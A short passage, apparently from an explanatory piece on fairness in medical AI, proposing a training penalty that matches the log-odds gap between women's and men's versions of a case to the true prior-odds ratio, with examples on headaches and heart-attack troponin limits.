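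A better target would be the right difference between the two versions of a case instead of no difference. For each disease, training could penalise

(log-odds for the woman − log-odds for the man − log r)²

where r is the true ratio of women's prior odds to men's, assuming the symptoms are equally strong evidence in both. In the invented service r is 3.3, so a model that used a ratio of 11 would pay a penalty, and so would one that treated men and women alike. For housing or insurance, r would usually be 1, and the formula would ask for identical answers.

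The penalty should apply to the probability of each disease, not to the advice. In Wong's headache case, a young woman's higher chance of idiopathic intracranial hypertension may be a reason to see her sooner, and forcing the two patients' advice to match could hide that reason.

None of the training methods described here uses such a target, which would require a reliable value of r. For heart attacks, even the recorded ratio can depend on the laboratory's troponin limit, as it did in Edinburgh.
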